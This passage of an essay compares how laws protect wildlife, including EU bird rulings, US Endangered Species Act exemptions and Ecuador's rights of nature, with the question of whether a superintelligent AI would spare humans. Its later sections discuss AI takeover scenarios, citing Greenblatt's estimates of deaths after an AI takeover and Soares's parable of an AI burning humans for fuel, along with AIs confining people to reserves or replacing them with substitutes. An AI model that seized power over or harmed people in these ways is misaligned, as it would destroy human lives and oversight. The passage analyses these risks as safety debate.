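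Birds come under a separate directive, and *Skydda Skogen* left some doubt about how far the same reasoning applied to them. The Court settled this on 1 August 2025 in *Voore Mets*, a case from Estonia. Officials had stopped timber companies from felling during the nesting season in forests with about ten pairs of breeding birds per hectare. The Court held that the ban on deliberately killing birds and destroying their nests also covers loggers who accept that their work will do this, whether or not the birds are rare.

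A logger can often comply by waiting until the chicks have flown, but this doesn't protect the forest. The EU's Habitats Directive goes further for the animals it covers by banning damage to their breeding and resting places, whether or not it is deliberate. Governments can make exceptions, including for important economic reasons, if there is no satisfactory alternative and the species stays in good condition.

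Even this broad ban has a gap, because laws about killing work best when one person's act causes a death he could foresee, and much side-effect harm is the sum of many small acts. Europe's farmland birds have declined by more than half since 1980, largely because of intensive farming. A farmer who sprays his wheat leaves fewer insects for birds to eat, but he may never know that a particular chick starved as a result.

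### A rule against attack

The table compares how these rules treat three loggers. The first fells a tree to kill the protected birds nesting in it. The second knows the birds are there but fells the tree only for its timber. The third clears the forest where the birds feed, and some of the birds later starve.

| Rule | Wants to kill the birds | Wants the timber, knows of the nest | Clears the feeding ground |
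|---|---|---|---|
| Endangered Species Act, with the 1981 definition | Illegal | Illegal without a permit | Illegal without a permit, if the deaths can be proved |
| Endangered Species Act, under the September 2026 memo | Illegal | Legal | Legal |
| Migratory Bird Treaty Act, as the government now reads it | Illegal | Legal | Legal |
| EU Birds Directive, after *Voore Mets* | Illegal | Illegal without an exception | Depends on what the logger foresaw |

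All four forbid attacking the birds. But few loggers want to kill birds, so a law that forbids only attacks would hardly change how they work.

A rule against attacking people could leave a similar gap. In the earlier valley example, an AI that covered the last farms with solar panels would not be attacking anyone, and by Scalia's test it would not have "taken" the people who starved. The European test would forbid the AI to go ahead if it knew those people would die. That test should restrain a superintelligence more than it restrains a logger, because a superintelligence could foresee far more of the consequences of its actions.

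The law already protects people better than bats. In many countries, a person who blows up an aircraft to collect the insurance on its cargo is guilty of murder, even if he would be glad if the passengers survived. But the law has been much less strict about taking away the land people live on. For example, the Highland landlords who evicted their tenants to make room for sheep mostly acted legally.

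## What happens when protecting a species becomes costly?

When protecting a species becomes expensive, governments often weaken the protection. They tend to put parks on land few people want or relax the rules for an animal that has become a nuisance, and they seldom openly permit an extinction. Some expensive protections have still lasted for decades, mainly where courts enforced them or many voters were fond of the animal.

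### A small fish and a nearly finished dam

In 1967 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that builds dams and sells electricity, began work on the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River. Six years later the zoologist David Etnier found an unknown fish there, about three inches long, and called it the snail darter because it ate snails. As far as anyone knew, it lived only in this shallow, fast-flowing river, which the dam would turn into a lake. The government listed the fish as endangered in 1975, and a law student named Hiram Hill and others sued to stop the dam.

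In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the fish, although the dam was almost complete and Congress had spent more than $100 million on it. The ESA's rule against jeopardising a listed species made no exception for federal projects already under way. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had meant to "halt and reverse the trend toward species extinction, whatever the cost". He thought judges had no right to weigh the fish against the dam, because Congress had already decided which mattered more. Justice Lewis Powell dissented. He thought the result absurd and predicted that Congress would change the law.

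Congress did so within months. It created the Endangered Species Committee, a group of senior officials who could exempt a project from the rule. People soon nicknamed it the "God Squad" because it had the power to decide whether a species lived.

In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt the Tellico Dam. Charles Schultze, a committee member and the president's chief economic adviser, pointed out that the dam's benefits would not cover even the cost of finishing it. But the dam's supporters in Congress added an exemption to a spending bill that summer. President Jimmy Carter signed the bill, and the TVA closed the dam's gates in November.

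Sparing the fish would probably have saved taxpayers money. But the dam's backers in Tennessee would have lost a project they had wanted for years, and they had more influence in Congress than the fish's defenders did. A protection can therefore fail because a few powerful people would lose a lot from it, even if everyone else would lose little.

The dam displaced people too. The TVA bought out more than 300 families, some against their will, and the reservoir flooded the sites of old Cherokee towns and graves. Cherokee plaintiffs argued in court that the flooding violated their freedom of religion, but they lost, and their suit did not delay the dam for as long as legal protection of the fish had.

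The snail darter survived. Biologists had moved some to other rivers and later found more that nobody had known about, and the government took the fish off the endangered list in 2022. In 2025 a team of biologists concluded that it was an eastern population of another darter, not a separate species.

### The committee's test

The committee has six permanent members, including the secretaries of the interior, agriculture and the army, and the president appoints another from each state affected. An exemption needs five votes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *ESA "God Squad" Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026), the committee must grant one to an applicant if four conditions hold:

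1. The project has no reasonable and prudent alternative.
2. Its benefits clearly outweigh those of any other course that would conserve the species, and it is in the public interest.
3. It is of regional or national significance.
4. Neither the agency nor the company has already committed resources in a way that rules out alternatives.

The fourth condition discourages agencies from building most of a dam before asking permission. The committee must also require reasonable measures to limit the damage. It can consider an ordinary application only after wildlife officials have found that the project would break the law and after a public hearing.

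Under a separate, much simpler clause, the committee "shall grant" an exemption if the secretary of defence finds it necessary for national security. The Act doesn't define national security or set out what the secretary has to show. Nobody used this clause until 2026.

### Counting the exemptions

The exemption of March 2026 was the third since the Act became law, although Legal Newsline called it the first. *Meet the 'God Squad,' the Powerful Endangered Species Panel* (Greene, 2026) lists the committee's three earlier decisions, two of which granted exemptions. Three other applications ended before the committee had to decide.

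| Year | Project | Animal at risk | Committee's decision | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Grayrocks Dam, Wyoming | Whooping crane | Granted | The dam went ahead, with money for crane habitat |
| 1979 | Tellico Dam, Tennessee | Snail darter | Refused | Congress exempted the dam |
| 1992 | Federal timber sales, Oregon | Northern spotted owl | Granted for 13 of 44 sales | The government withdrew its request |
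| 2026 | Oil and gas in the Gulf of Mexico | Rice's whale and others | Granted | The exemption is in force |

Much of the confusion comes from the 1992 owl exemption, which Earthjustice, a group of environmental lawyers challenging the 2026 decision, describes as overturned in court. More precisely, an appeals court ordered an inquiry in 1993 into whether White House officials had privately lobbied committee members, and the new Clinton administration then dropped the exemption request. Grayrocks is therefore the only exemption before 2026 that a project relied on, and its builders had agreed to pay $7.5 million into a trust for the cranes.

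### Oil and the last fifty Rice's whales

Rice's whale lives only in the Gulf of Mexico, and government biologists estimate that about 50 remain. In May 2025 federal officials concluded that the Gulf's oil and gas programme was likely to jeopardise the species because ships might hit the whales. A Trump administration analysis found that the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 had killed 17% of the population, according to Grist's *Trump's 'God Squad' blocks endangered-species protections in the Gulf of Mexico*.

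The officials also proposed a way to continue drilling, using new technology to detect whales so that ships could avoid them. Environmental groups thought the technology was speculative and wanted ships to slow down, so they sued. Louisiana, Chevron and an oil industry association also sued, because they thought the requirement was too strict.

The committee met on 31 March 2026, about a month into a war with Iran that had closed the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil route. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told its members that domestic oil was essential to national security and that environmental lawsuits threatened the supply. After about 15 minutes, they voted unanimously to exempt all federally regulated oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico. Most said that Hegseth's finding left them no choice.

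Under the ordinary test, the committee would have struggled to grant this exemption, because the government itself had already identified an alternative. The exemption also covered a whole industry, whereas earlier cases had concerned particular projects. By Earthjustice's count, it could affect at least 20 endangered or threatened species.

The Gulf produces about 2 million barrels of oil a day, almost 15% of American output (Brown, 2026, *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling*), so a court order that stopped drilling would have been serious. But the plaintiffs say that production was at record levels with the protections in place. In 2024, when a judge struck down an earlier official analysis of the drilling, she delayed the ruling's effect to give the government time to write a new one. The whale lost its protection because a lawsuit might have stopped drilling,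 before the protection was known to have reduced oil production.

### What the exemption left in place

The order seems to keep some safeguards. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order defines the exempted activities to include the measures for avoiding or reducing harm that were in the officials' 2025 analysis. The committee said it didn't have to require such measures in a national security case, but that the ones in Hegseth's findings would be enough if it did.

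The ESA's measures for preventing the killing of whales may be unenforceable. In *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge to Key ESA Decision for Oil and Gas*, the lawyers Noe, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tell oil companies that these measures no longer bind them, but warn that the Marine Mammal Protection Act still applies and has no committee that could waive it entirely. That law protects whales, but not the sea turtles and sturgeon that drilling also endangers.

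The exemption has made it harder to argue about the whale in court. In June a judge in Maryland dismissed the environmental groups' lawsuit over the 2025 analysis as moot because drilling no longer had to comply with the Act, according to *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis* (Farah, 2026).

Other groups challenged the exemption itself. The U.S. government argued in its *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (2026) that only an appeals court could hear such a case. NRDC (2026), an environmental group, replied that a district court could hear it because the committee had exceeded its powers. On 23 November 2026 a federal court dismissed a challenge for lack of jurisdiction, so it did not decide whether the exemption was legal.

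Meanwhile, the government keeps selling drilling rights. It put more than 81.2 million acres of the Gulf up for auction in August, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Third Gulf Oil Lease Sale Held Without Environmental Review* (2026).

### Parks on land that few people want

Governments can avoid most such conflicts by protecting places where nobody plans to build or farm. In *High and Far* (2009), Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff tested whether governments do this in 147 countries. They compared protected land with the rest of each country by elevation, slope, distance from roads and cities, and suitability for farming.

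In most countries, the protected land was higher, steeper and more remote than other land. Within a country, the areas with the strictest protection tended to be the most remote. Governments had mostly protected land that people were unlikely to clear anyway.

Parks can look more effective than they are when they are on land that people were unlikely to clear anyway. Suppose nobody clears any forest inside a mountain park, while people clear 20% of the forest in the rest of the country. The park seems to have saved 20% of its forest. But if people cleared only 4% of the unprotected forest on equally steep and remote land, the park probably saved only about 4%.

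In a second study, published in 2011, Joppa and Pfaff made this kind of comparison for the same 147 countries. Protection still reduced clearing in three-quarters of them, but comparing similar land cut the estimated benefit by at least half in about 80% of countries.

Governments have sensible reasons to protect remote places. They can afford more land where it is cheap, and a park may become useful later if someone builds a road to it. But a park on a mountain does not help a frog that lives in the lowlands. Most of the hectares that governments have set aside would have satisfied Swanson's rule without their help.

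### Shrinking the parks

Governments also reduce protection for parks they have already created. In *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters*, Rachel Golden Kroner and colleagues (2019) found 3,749 cases in 73 countries between 1892 and 2018 in which a law or official decision weakened the rules in a protected area, made it smaller or abolished it. In an early case, the US Congress removed more than a quarter of Yosemite National Park in 1905, partly to allow mining and logging.

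These decisions took about 520,000 square kilometres out of protection, an area roughly the size of Spain, and weakened the rules in another 1.66 million. About 62% of them were associated with industrial-scale extraction or development, such as mines, oil wells and dams. Governments made 78% of them after 2000, although newer decisions are also easier to find in the records.

The area removed from protection over 126 years equals less than 3% of the around 20 million square kilometres of land that governments protected in 2018. Some cuts were later reversed. President Donald Trump cut Bears Ears, a national monument in Utah, by about 85% in 2017, and President Joe Biden restored it in 2021. On these figures, most parks last. But many of them are on land that few people want, so their survival is weak evidence of what a government would do if protecting them became expensive.

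### The return of the wolf

Protecting a species can become costly when the species recovers. After the European Union's 1992 Habitats Directive gave wolves strict protection in most member states, they spread back into countries where people had wiped them out. The European Commission estimated that the EU had about 11,000 wolves in 2012 and more than 20,000 in 2023. It also estimated that wolves killed at least 65,000 farm animals a year.

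That was fewer than one in a thousand of the EU's sheep, but the losses fell mostly on shepherds in a few hilly regions. Governments often help pay for fences and guard dogs, which reduce the losses, but shepherds still have to maintain the fences and feed the dogs.

In 2025 the EU moved the wolf from its list of strictly protected animals to a list of animals that people may hunt under certain conditions. The European Parliament approved the change by 371 votes to 162. Member states must still maintain their wolf populations in good condition and may keep stricter rules.

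The change weakened protection for individual wolves more than for the species. Under strict protection, a government had to justify an exception before anyone could kill a wolf. Now a country can allow regular hunting as long as enough wolves remain. Supporters see the change as proof that conservation succeeded. Critics noted that the last EU-wide assessment before the vote had found the species in poor condition in six of the seven natural regions assessed.

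As with Rice's whale, most people who value the wolf live far from it and bear little of the cost of protecting it.

### Wild horses in government pastures

Wild horses are a better example of what affection can do. They descend from horses that Europeans brought to America, and by the mid-twentieth century people were rounding them up from trucks and aircraft to sell as pet food. Velma Johnston, a Nevada secretary whose opponents called her Wild Horse Annie, campaigned against the roundups for years, and thousands of schoolchildren wrote to Congress.

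In 1971 Congress unanimously passed the Wild Free-Roaming Horses and Burros Act. Officials estimated that there were about 25,000 wild horses and burros (small donkeys), and Congress worried that they were "fast disappearing". The Act called them "living symbols of the historic and pioneer spirit of the West" and made it a crime to capture or kill them on most federal land.

Few predators kill adult horses, and a herd can grow by 15 to 20% a year, doubling in about four to five years. The horses eat the same grass as the cattle that ranchers pay to graze on federal land, and large herds can damage springs and the habitat of native birds. In 1978 Congress therefore told the government to remove animals that the land could not support.

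The Bureau of Land Management, which manages most of this land, now aims for a total of about 25,600 horses and burros, close to the number that alarmed Congress in 1971. The bureau estimated that about 73,000 lived on the range in March 2025, nearly three times its target.

Ranchers and horse advocates disagree about which animals are surplus. If each of those 73,000 horses ate as much as a cow, they would need about 876,000 cow-months of grazing a year, while ranchers pay the bureau for roughly eight or nine million. But cattle graze on far more land than the horses do, and ranchers can move them when the grass runs short. A 2013 review by the National Research Council criticised the way the bureau set limits on horse numbers, and found that rounding up horses helped the remaining ones breed faster because they had more to eat.

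Private owners adopt some of the captured animals, but more than 60,000 now live in corrals and rented pastures, where many will stay until they die. Keeping them costs about $100 million a year, around two-thirds of the bureau's spending on the programme. That leaves less money for the fertility drugs that could slow the herds' growth.

Under the 1978 changes, the bureau is supposed to kill healthy surplus horses that nobody will adopt. Congress has forbidden this in its annual spending bills for most of the time since the late 1980s. The first Trump administration asked Congress to lift the ban in 2017, and Congress refused.

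The bureau tried paying people $1,000 to adopt a horse, but journalists found that some of the horses ended up at auctions where slaughterhouse buyers bid. A federal judge struck down the scheme in 2025. That same year, an appeals court ruled against the bureau's plan to remove whole herds from a part of Wyoming where public and private land alternate in a checkerboard pattern.

People's affection for these horses has kept them alive long after they became a burden, and no government has spent as much on a comparable number of frogs. But it has not kept the horses free, since officials separate many of them from their herds, geld the males and hold them in places the public seldom sees. The horses are safer there than orangutans are in a forest someone wants to clear, but they live somewhat more like livestock than like the wild animals Congress set out to protect.

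### Costly protections that lasted

The northern spotted owl is probably the best evidence that an expensive protection can last. After judges stopped much of the logging in the owl's forests, the government adopted the Northwest Forest Plan in 1994, which covered about 24 million acres of federal land in Washington, Oregon and California. Logging on that land fell by around four-fifths from its 1980s level. Sawmills closed and thousands of people lost their jobs, though economists disagree about how many of those jobs automation would have eliminated anyway. The plan has restricted logging across the region for three decades, while the 1992 exemption would have allowed only 13 timber sales.

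In 1993 San Bernardino County in California moved the site of a large planned hospital by about 250 feet to spare the habitat of the Delhi Sands flower-loving fly. The move delayed the hospital and cost about $3 million, though probably few of the county's residents had any wish to see the fly.

In 2024, workers finished removing four hydroelectric dams from the Klamath River, near the California-Oregon border, mainly to help salmon. The project cost about $450 million, and Native American tribes had campaigned for it for more than twenty years. But the dams' owner also had a financial reason to agree, because renewing its licence would have required it to build ways for fish to get past the dams, which would probably have cost it more than giving them up.

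According to *Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision of the US Endangered Species Act* (Jacob Malcom and Ya-Wei Li, 2015), the Fish and Wildlife Service reviewed 88,290 federal projects or permits between January 2008 and April 2015. It did not stop any of them, or force extensive changes, because of a finding that the project would jeopardise a species. The rarity of formal exemptions may therefore not show that the ESA withstands pressure, since the Service so rarely gave projects a reason to seek one.

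Agencies rarely need an exemption if officials hardly ever tell them to stop. Many projects do no serious harm, and planners often change the others early on, so part of this record reflects species being protected at little expense. The record may also reflect officials avoiding findings that would provoke a fight. Either way, three exemptions in almost fifty years are not evidence that the Act protected the species in every other conflict.

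### Would legal rights protect nature better?

Ecuador has tried a stronger kind of law. Its 2008 constitution gives nature, or Pachamama, a right to exist and to maintain its natural cycles. Anyone can ask a court to enforce this right without showing that the damage would affect them personally. Justice Douglas had wanted something similar for the valley in the *Sierra Club* case.

In November 2021, the Constitutional Court applied the right to Los Cedros, a cloud forest reserve in the Andes. The government had allowed a state mining company and its Canadian partner to look for copper and gold in about two-thirds of the reserve. The forest is home to the critically endangered brown-headed spider monkey and to many species that live in only a small area.

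The government argued that exploration would do little damage. The judges answered that nobody knew enough about the forest to be sure, and that this uncertainty called for caution because the damage might include extinction. They cancelled the permits and banned mining throughout the reserve. They also found that the government had failed to consult the people who lived nearby.

The mining companies left Los Cedros, and the forest still stands. This is a better result than *TVA v. Hill* achieved for the snail darter's river, because Congress overrode the Supreme Court in little more than a year. An ordinary law could not have overridden the Ecuadorian decision, because the right is in the constitution. But an unbuilt mine has few workers or customers to defend it, so stopping mining at Los Cedros was easier than shutting down a working oil field would have been.

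Other cases went worse for nature. In 2013 an Ecuadorian judge rejected a claim against Mirador, a large open-pit copper mine in the Amazon, and the mine began production in 2019. The outcomes may have differed partly because of the judges, since by 2021 the Constitutional Court had several new members who took nature's rights more seriously.

The court has extended the right to individual animals, within limits. In 2022 it ruled on Estrellita, a woolly monkey that a librarian had kept at home for 18 years. Officials had seized her and taken her to a zoo, where she died within weeks. The judges held that wild animals have rights of their own and that both the librarian and the officials had violated Estrellita's. They also accepted that people may hunt, fish and farm, so the ruling gives little protection to animals used for food.

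The harder test has been Yasuní, a national park in the Amazon with an oil field that was already producing. In a referendum in August 2023, about 59% of voters chose to leave the oil in the ground, though the government warned this would cost it billions of dollars. The Constitutional Court had given officials a year to shut the field down. By the deadline, they had closed only a few of nearly 250 wells, and they said the rest would take at least five more years.

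Ecuador's President Daniel Noboa, who wants more mining, merged the environment ministry into the energy and mining ministry in 2025. He also asked voters to approve an assembly to write a new constitution, which could have dropped the rights of nature. They rejected it in November 2025 by about 62% to 38%.

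## Would valuing human existence be enough to protect people?

An AI that liked having humans around would probably keep some of them, since this would take only a tiny share of its resources once it could draw on the whole solar system. But this would not protect any particular person. The AI might be just as satisfied with a few thousand people, a more convenient species descended from humans, or a good set of records. And while it had only the Earth, keeping everyone would take a lot of its resources. People would be safer if the AI cared about each of them, though nobody yet knows how to make sure of that.

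### Musk's chimpanzees

Elon Musk has often argued that an AI might spare people because it valued their existence. In April 2023 he announced plans for "TruthGPT", an AI that would try to understand the universe. According to Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*, he thought such an AI would be unlikely to wipe humans out "because we are an interesting part of the universe". The magazine Man of Many quotes him as saying that people could hunt down every chimpanzee, but "We're actually glad that they exist, and we aspire to protect their habitats." Being glad that chimpanzees exist is a form of existence value, and Musk hoped an AI would feel something similar towards people.

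In 2018 Musk had used the same animals as a warning. Axios' *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines* quotes him saying that when humans became much smarter than other primates, they pushed them "into a very small habitat". He compared the remaining jungles to big cages and called this "one possible outcome for us".

The chimpanzee's recent history fits the warning better. The species is endangered, and the number of western chimpanzees fell by about 80% between 1990 and 2014 as people hunted them and cleared their forests. Musk is still right that people could have killed all the chimpanzees but haven't, and that governments have set aside parks for them.

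Human curiosity has sometimes harmed chimpanzees. American laboratories once kept more than a thousand of them and infected some with hepatitis and HIV, because chimpanzees are so similar to humans. The US National Institutes of Health stopped supporting such research only in 2015. An AI that found humans interesting might likewise want to experiment on them.

Musk gave a fuller version of the argument in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said an AI that wanted to understand the universe would want to see how humanity developed, because humans are "more interesting than rocks". Patel replied that humans might still be less interesting than whatever an AI could make out of them. Musk answered that if an AI wiped out humanity, it would gain very few extra robots, all much the same, and lose the information associated with humanity. Patel pointed out that an AI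 could make a million different kinds of robot.

Patel had the stronger argument, because a curious AI would compare humans with everything else it could do with the Earth, not just with something as dull as rocks. He also doubted that being good at finding the truth in physics would make an AI care about people, since Soviet and Nazi scientists had made real discoveries. Musk granted that he was talking about probabilities, not certainties. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called Musk's ideas on the subject "confused at best".

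Musk has since offered another reason for hope. In an interview broadcast in October 2026, he suggested that a superintelligence might have little interest in ruling humans, just as people seldom go out of their way to interfere with chimpanzees in a forest, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026). This would protect people only if the AI had no use for the land and resources they need.

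On a podcast published on 1 December, Musk argued for preserving humanity as a safeguard in case digital minds turned out to be vulnerable, according to Radar Digital's *Elon Musk predicts humans will worship AI as a god*. This is a different kind of reason, because the AI would keep people for their usefulness. But a backup needs only enough people to start again, and the AI would stop needing it once it had made its own systems secure.

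### How little an AI would have to care

Musk's remark about the few extra robots resembles Christiano's argument, in a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, that even a very weak wish to keep people alive would outweigh what an AI could gain by killing them. Christiano expects such a wish because human societies would spend far more than a trillionth of their income on things they barely care about, such as treating fictional characters well and respecting gods whom people are fairly sure don't exist.

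Humans would have a stronger claim on an AI's attention than fictional characters have on a reader's, because humans would have built the AI and interacted with it. Christiano thought that preferences form messily and that few minds have simple ones. He could imagine putting the chance that an AI would care a little about humans as low as 50%, but not 10%.

An AI might also spare people for strategic reasons. It might suspect that other powerful beings exist and would treat it better if it had been kind to a weaker species, or that aliens would pay for living humans. Soares said one such argument seemed like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he looked at it closely, though he did not rule out humanity ending up in an alien zoo. One commenter thought people relied on helpful aliens once they had given up on solving the problem themselves.

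In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated how likely AIs with the wrong goals would be to kill people if they had already taken over. He called his estimates extremely rough. At first he gave a 50% chance that the AIs would kill more than 99% of people and, if they did, a two-thirds chance that they would kill everyone, which implies a one-in-three chance of extinction. He later lowered his estimates to about a 20% chance that they would kill more than 99% of people and a 40% chance that they would kill more than half.

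Even the lower figures imply that a takeover would kill at least 30% of people on average, or about 2.4 billion. Greenblatt expected some survivors because he thought AIs might be slightly kind or have reasons to trade, but he wrote that it seemed "totally insane to depend on this". His later essay, Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, also concludes that a large fraction of people would die, but probably not everyone. He did not think anyone's plans should depend much on whether the expected share of deaths was 25% or 90%.

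A slight preference for keeping humans alive is therefore a much stronger reason to expect that the species will survive than that any particular person will. It does little to prevent a war in which an AI kills people to avoid losing.

### Why an AI might prefer a substitute

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. They have two answers to the hope that an AI would care slightly about humans. It might not care at all, and if it did, something other than living humans might satisfy it better.

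Soares gave the first answer in his earlier post. He thought that making an AI care about humans even slightly, in a way that lasted as it grew more capable and examined its own values, would be almost as hard as making it fully share human values. Christiano expected a little care to arise by accident. Soares thought this was possible, but that the AI would then care about "something kinda like humans".

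Human tastes show how that could happen. In an example Yudkowsky and Soares use in the book, people evolved to like sweet things because sugar gave their ancestors energy, but many now satisfy that taste with artificial sweeteners that provide almost none. An AI trained to be helpful might similarly come to like some feature of its conversations with people, such as expressions of thanks. Once it was powerful enough, it could produce endless expressions of thanks without any people.

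The book's online supplement includes a parable that Soares wrote in 2023, in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*. In it, an AI burns every human for fuel and then fills galaxies with "puppet shows" that have no audience. In these shows, vaguely human-shaped figures that feel nothing perform whatever the AI's training taught it to want.

Soares made the same point about horses. He agreed that an AI would not kill humans if it enjoyed having them around, as people enjoy having horses. But it would have to enjoy them more than anything it could build from the same atoms. People could not turn a horse into something they liked better.

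People often insist on the real thing. Krutilla's wilderness lovers would not accept a convincing model of a canyon, and few people who love orangutans would be content with robot ones. If an AI picked up this preference from human writing, actual humans would be safer. However, this preference is only one of many human attitudes, and an AI could care slightly about humans without caring whether they are real.

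This reply applies most strongly to an AI that pursues its preferences to the limit. A less driven AI might leave people alone out of habit or good manners and never look for something it would like better, much as most gardeners never ask whether they would prefer another bird to a robin. Christiano and Soares disagree mostly about which kind of AI companies will build. Today's AIs are poor evidence because none of them could replace humanity.

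### A conservation budget for humans

The money people spend on wildlife offers a rough way to judge how much care would be enough. The $121 billion that people spend each year on protecting biodiversity is about 0.11% of world output, which is roughly $110 trillion. The Earth receives about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's light. If an AI that controlled all of that light spent the same share of it on humans as people spend on wildlife, the budget would exceed the cost of leaving the Earth its sunlight by a factor of:

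0.0011 / (4.5 × 10^-10) ≈ 2.4 million

The United Nations Environment Programme counts more kinds of spending, including some on sustainable farming, and puts the 2022 total at about $200 billion. That would raise the factor to about 4 million. On either figure, an AI could be a million times less generous to humans than humans are to wildlife and still leave the Earth its sunlight.

The result is very different for an AI that has only the Earth. If it set aside 0.11% of the land for people, they would have about 164,000 square kilometres, the size of Tunisia. Farms and pastures now cover about 48 million square kilometres, or 32% of the land, an average of 0.6 hectares per person. At that average, the land set aside would feed about 27 million people. If they gave up pasture and lived on crops alone, it might feed 80 million, or 1% of the people now alive.

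| What the AI controls | Share that people need | Share the AI gives them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the Sun's light | 0.000000045% | 0.11% | 2.4 million times enough |
| Resources equal to 300 Earths | 0.11% | 0.11% | Just enough |
| The Earth's land | 32% | 0.11% | Enough for about one person in 300 |

An AI as generous as people are to wildlife could therefore support everyone once it had about 300 times the Earth's resources, which is less than a millionth of what the Sun provides. If its resources doubled every year, it would reach that point in about eight years. Until then, the AI would have to be more generous than people are to wildlife, or people would need some power of their own.

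This also explains why spending 0.11% of world output on conservation has not saved the orangutan. Wild animals share a planet with the people paying to protect them, and people want to farm much of the land the animals need. If an AI spent a similar share of its output on protecting humans, they might do better, but only because the AI could get most of what it wanted away from Earth.

A budget share also doesn't measure the harm done by the rest of the spending. The same UN agency estimated that companies and governments spend nearly $7 trillion a year on activities that directly harm nature, about 35 times what they spend on helping it. An AI could likewise set aside a generous reserve for humans while its factories heated the planet. To keep people alive, it would have to limit all its other activities on Earth, and it might drop those limits under pressure, as American officials did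 with Rice's whale when they feared for the oil supply.

This arithmetic shows how small a preference would be enough, but not that an AI would set aside anything. An AI with no preference at all would give people nothing, however rich it became.

### What the AI might keep

An AI that valued humanity's existence could preserve it without keeping all eight billion people alive. A common rule of thumb in conservation biology is that a species needs about 500 breeding adults to keep its genetic variety in the long term. An AI that kept 10,000 people to be safe would spare about one in 800,000.

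People in Desvousges's survey offered hardly more money to save 200,000 birds than to save 2,000. If an AI's concern for humans rose just as slowly with their number, keeping the first few thousand would give it most of what it wanted, and it might see little point in keeping more.

The survivors could live in a reserve. Soares allowed that humanity might get "a small future on a spare asteroid-turned-computer" or, with luck, perhaps a star of its own. A reserve could be comfortable, and an AI with the resources of a solar system could make it enormous. But its residents would have no say over its borders, and anyone the AI left outside them might die.

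Later generations might not be much like people today. Humans are fond of dogs but have bred them to suit human tastes, and many pugs struggle to breathe because their owners like flat faces. Soares expected that even people who set out to preserve nature might alter it deeply, for instance to make it prettier or to end the suffering of wild animals. He thought that an AI that preserved humanity in that spirit would produce a "fascimile" (his spelling) of it. The AI might remove grief, stubbornness, or whatever else it found unattractive in people.

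An AI that valued human existence might also decide that records were enough. When the last male northern white rhino died in 2018, only two females remained, but scientists had frozen cells from several of the animals and have since made embryos. An AI could store human DNA and detailed brain scans for much less than it would cost to feed eight billion people. This option weakens Musk's argument that the AI would lose information by wiping out humanity, because good records would preserve much of what it knew about people, though not what they would have done next.

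Greenblatt did not count it as killing if an AI froze everyone's brains and later revived them. Philosophers have long disputed whether the revived person would be the same one, particularly if the AI built a new body or ran the mind on a computer. Even if the person would be the same, people would have to trust the AI to revive them, and an AI that wanted only to keep humanity stored would have no reason to revive anyone.

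### Caring about each person

Existence value is a poor fit for what most people want from a superintelligence, which is that it not kill them or their families. A commenter on Soares's post described a better fit, in which an AI might respect the boundaries of any being that matters morally. It would leave humans alone because they were already there, but it would have no wish to create them if none existed, and it would treat a race of intelligent octopuses the same way. Such an AI might never think about preserving the species, but it would not replace living people with a smaller or prettier population.

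Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs Safe Superintelligence, has proposed something close to this. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said AI companies should try to build an AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically", meaning all beings that can feel.

He thought this might be easier to achieve than an AI that cared only about humans, because the AI would be sentient itself. He suggested that people understand others partly with the same brain circuits they use to understand themselves, because that is the most efficient way, and that their empathy for animals may be a by-product. An AI that understood people by comparing them with itself might come to care about them for the same reason.

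Yudkowsky and Soares doubt the premise because they think a superintelligence would not necessarily be conscious. Sutskever's comparison with animals is also less reassuring than it sounds. He conceded to Patel that human empathy for animals might not be strong enough, and years earlier he had pointed out that people who love animals still build highways without asking them. If an AI's empathy for humans arose in the same way, it might be just as easy to override.

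Patel objected that most sentient beings will eventually be AIs, perhaps quadrillions of them. If eight billion people and eight quadrillion AIs all got equal shares, humans would together receive a millionth of everything. A millionth of the Sun's light is still more than 2,000 times what the Earth receives, so people could live very well. But a millionth of the Earth's land is only about 150 square kilometres, so here too people would be in most danger before the AIs had spread beyond the Earth.

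An AI that cared about sentient life might not divide resources equally. A human body uses about 100 watts, not counting the energy used to produce its food. If an artificial mind could be just as happy on one watt, an AI that wanted as much happiness as possible would get more by replacing people with such minds. To protect anybody, the AI would have to respect what each person wants, including the wish to stay alive, rather than just add up how everyone feels. Sutskever seemed aware of this problem when he told Patel that if a sufficiently powerful system cared for sentient life "in a very single-minded way", people might not like the results.

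He also accepted that care for sentient life might not be the best goal, and he wanted AI companies to have a short list of such ideas to choose from. He thought capping the power of the strongest AIs would help a great deal, though he did not know how to do it. If the first few very powerful systems cared about people, he expected things to go well "for quite some time". In the long run, he thought people might have to merge with AI through brain implants to keep taking part in decisions, a solution he said he disliked.

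AIs that cared about individual people could still fail to preserve the species. Greenblatt mentioned that AIs might let everyone live out a normal lifespan and then not continue human civilisation. Someone who mainly wants to grow old in peace might accept that, and would certainly prefer it to a reserve for 10,000 strangers. Anyone who cares most about what humanity might become would probably prefer the reserve.

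### What an elite would care about

A human elite that wanted the species to survive could ensure that by surviving itself, without keeping anyone else alive. Existence value would therefore give other people even less protection from an elite than from a superintelligence.

The elite might value the existence of particular peoples or ways of life yet be indifferent to the individuals involved. In 1815 the chief of Glengarry, Alasdair MacDonell, founded the Society of True Highlanders to preserve the dress, language and music of the Highlands, but he also evicted tenants from his estates.

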